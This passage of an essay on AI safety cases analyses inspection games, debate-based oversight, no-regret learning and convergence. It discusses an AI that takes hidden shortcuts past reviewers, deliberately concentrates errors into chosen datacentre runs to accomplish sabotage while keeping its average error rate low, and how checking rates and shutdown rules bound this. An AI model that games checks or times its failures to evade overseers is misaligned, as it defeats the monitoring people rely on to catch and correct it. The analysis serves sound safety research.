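The bounds can also be too lenient. A factor of 2.5 would allow the ten agents to wait an average of 2.5 hours, but an agent who picks a reviewer at random waits only 1.9 hours on average, whatever the others do. Piliouras and colleagues prove that, in games like this, outcomes within the bound can leave every player worse off than they could guarantee on their own. They also construct smooth games in which no-regret learners choose a dominated action in every round.

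Their third objection is that the ratio can change even if behaviour stays the same. If every request took an extra ten hours to process, the agents would have no reason to choose differently, but the minimum total would rise from 10 hours to 110 and the bound from 20 to 120, so the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.09. Subtracting a constant raises the ratio. Piliouras and colleagues show that if the delay formula can include a negative constant, no finite ratio covers all games with linear delays, even if every actual delay is positive.

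These three objections weaken a safety case less than they might seem to. A pessimistic limit still holds, and a developer can state it in hours or failures instead of as a ratio. No-regret learners would also wait at most 1.9 hours each in the example, because they do at least as well as any fixed choice, and therefore at least as well as a random one.

A more serious objection is that real learners may not have low regret, even in a potential game. Suppose many users choose between two identical routes, and the delay on each is the cube of the share of users who take it. The average delay is lowest when they split evenly. But if they react too strongly to the previous day's delays, nearly everyone takes one route one day and the other the next. The average delay then approaches eight times the minimum, since 1³ is eight times (1/2)³. Each user would have done better by staying on one route,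 so they have high regret and Roughgarden's theorem doesn't apply. Piliouras and colleagues prove that this overshooting occurs for every power, not just the cube, once the learning steps are large enough.

Even low regret leaves room for large swings, which Roughgarden calls "highly oscillatory behavior".

### Averages, peaks and single failures

In the inspection game, undetected shortcuts average 15% at the equilibrium, over every complete loop, and in the long run for any two no-regret learners. A guarantee that the rate never exceeds 20% also holds at the equilibrium, where the rate stays at 15%, but it can fail without convergence. If both sides start at 50%, the rate is above 20% for nearly a third of each loop and reaches about 48%.

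If each undetected shortcut takes an hour to repair no matter when someone finds it, the company needs only the first claim, because the average determines the total repair time. The company needs the second claim if it can repair only 20 shortcuts for every 100 tasks and the unrepaired ones cause further faults.

The safety case based on debate needs a claim about each run of the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, but argue that successful sabotage would take some number of bad actions, Z, within one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and Z is 30. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being an error, the chance of 30 or more errors in a given run is about one in five million. Now suppose that each action's chance of error is 5% in every fifth run and zero in the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but nearly one run in five contains at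 least 30 errors.

The agent might also choose when to fail. In a 2025 research agenda post, UK AISI notes that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the failures as random. A sufficiently advanced model, it says, could control where they fall. In the example, an agent could put 30 errors into every third run and still average a 1% error rate. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to combine errors from different runs but doesn't stop the agent from concentrating errors in one run.

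If a single bad action can cause the harm, even exact convergence doesn't help much. An agent that errs on 1% of actions has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 actions. Buhl and colleagues accept that their sketch fails in such settings. The fourth claim is then false by definition, and the third loses its support because retraining comes too late. They suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but say this would solve only part of the problem.

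Convergence matters most between these extremes, when several failures close together would do harm that the same number spread over a year would not.

### What equilibrium analysis can still do

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, defends the approach as a compromise. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), he argues that tests cannot cover every case in advance, and that proving a particular model always behaves safely seems very hard. A developer could instead prove that a training method is safe at equilibrium, then collect separate evidence that training has converged.

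UK AISI wrote in the same post that it was far from being able to build safety cases on such guarantees. Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders include Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, says that guarantees of convergence to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and to move actual training closer to those assumptions. It also says that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria.

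Equilibrium analysis is often more useful for finding a flaw than for proving safety. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and colleagues fixed one flaw after another in the rules of debate until they ran into obfuscated arguments, which they couldn't fix. Irving explained to 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the same problem appears in a simple theoretical model, so better training on the same game won't necessarily make debaters honest. He also said that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale, even in a toy model. He hopes theory will at least show developers which methods fail against a known obstacle.

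But an equilibrium calculation can also lead a developer to reject a measure that works. In Rauhut and Junker's experiment, heavier penalties reduced theft because inspectors didn't fully adjust to them. A negative result is more reliable when it doesn't depend on such adjustments. For instance, if a review process finds fewer than 25% of the shortcuts in the tasks it checks, no amount of checking would deter the AI, so a developer can reject the process before training anything.

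### Guarantees that do not depend on convergence

A developer can sometimes change the incentives so that there is no loop. Suppose investigators later trace a share r of unchecked shortcuts back to the AI, which then gets −3 instead of +1. An unchecked shortcut is then worth 1 − 4r to the AI on average. If r is above 25%, complying is better for the AI regardless of what the overseer does, and most learning rules will lead it to comply. The overseer can then learn to trust it. This works only if training can use evidence that may arrive months late.

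Giving both sides the same payoffs goes further and produces a potential game. The developer would then need to start training with enough oversight to avoid the equilibrium with no oversight, and keep the learning steps small enough that play doesn't overshoot.

A safety guarantee can instead cover every outcome that low-regret learning could produce. Suppose company policy requires checks on at least 30% of tasks, chosen at random, and every check finds any shortcut. A shortcut then lowers the AI's average payoff by at least 0.2 compared with complying. If the AI's average regret is at most 0.01 per task, it took shortcuts on at most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of tasks. With checks on half of the tasks, the limit would be 1%. The limit holds even if neither side's behavior converges, and the overseer may vary the checking rate as long as it never falls below the required minimum. But the limit applies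 only to the average, and it weakens if reviewers miss more shortcuts when shortcuts are rare.

The debate sketch relies on continued training with a bounded delay. Buhl and colleagues use Paul Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, in which ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Here ρ is the most harm one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions between updates. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. If the training signal lets through a share ε′ of errors, the bound has an extra term, ρε′T, and the average loss may never fall below about ρε′.

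Shorter delays between training updates limit how much harm can build up before training responds. If the AI started taking every shortcut just after an update and the overseer checked 25% of tasks, missed shortcuts would cause a loss of 375 over the next 100 tasks but only 37.5 over the next ten. The bound on total loss doesn't rule out bad periods, because it is a regret bound. Frequent updates can also keep a cycle going if each update overcorrects for the last.

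A developer who keeps training a system must also keep its safety case up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety-engineering critique of AI safety cases, stresses that they are dynamic documents and not fixed templates. If the argument depends on being near an equilibrium, the developer needs new evidence whenever the model or its overseers change.

The strongest guarantees come from limits that apply whatever the AI learns. Examples in the debate sketch are an offline datacentre, regular resets, and a rule that staff use a paper only if it passes every one of several separate debates. The first two restrict what the AI can do even if it is dishonest, as long as it can't interfere with them. The third depends on how well the debates work.

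In the inspection game, the overseer could check a random 25% of tasks and shut the AI down as soon as a check finds a shortcut. However the AI times its shortcuts, an average of at most three get through before a check finds one, and the chance that ten or more get through is about 6%. These limits hold even if the AI is at the worst point of a cycle, but only if the overseer keeps checking during long periods without a shortcut. Software can help by choosing the tasks and enforcing the shutdown. The limits also depend on reviewers recognising the shortcuts in the tasks they check. If they have only a 50% chance of recognising each one, the average rises to seven and the chance of ten or more to 26%.
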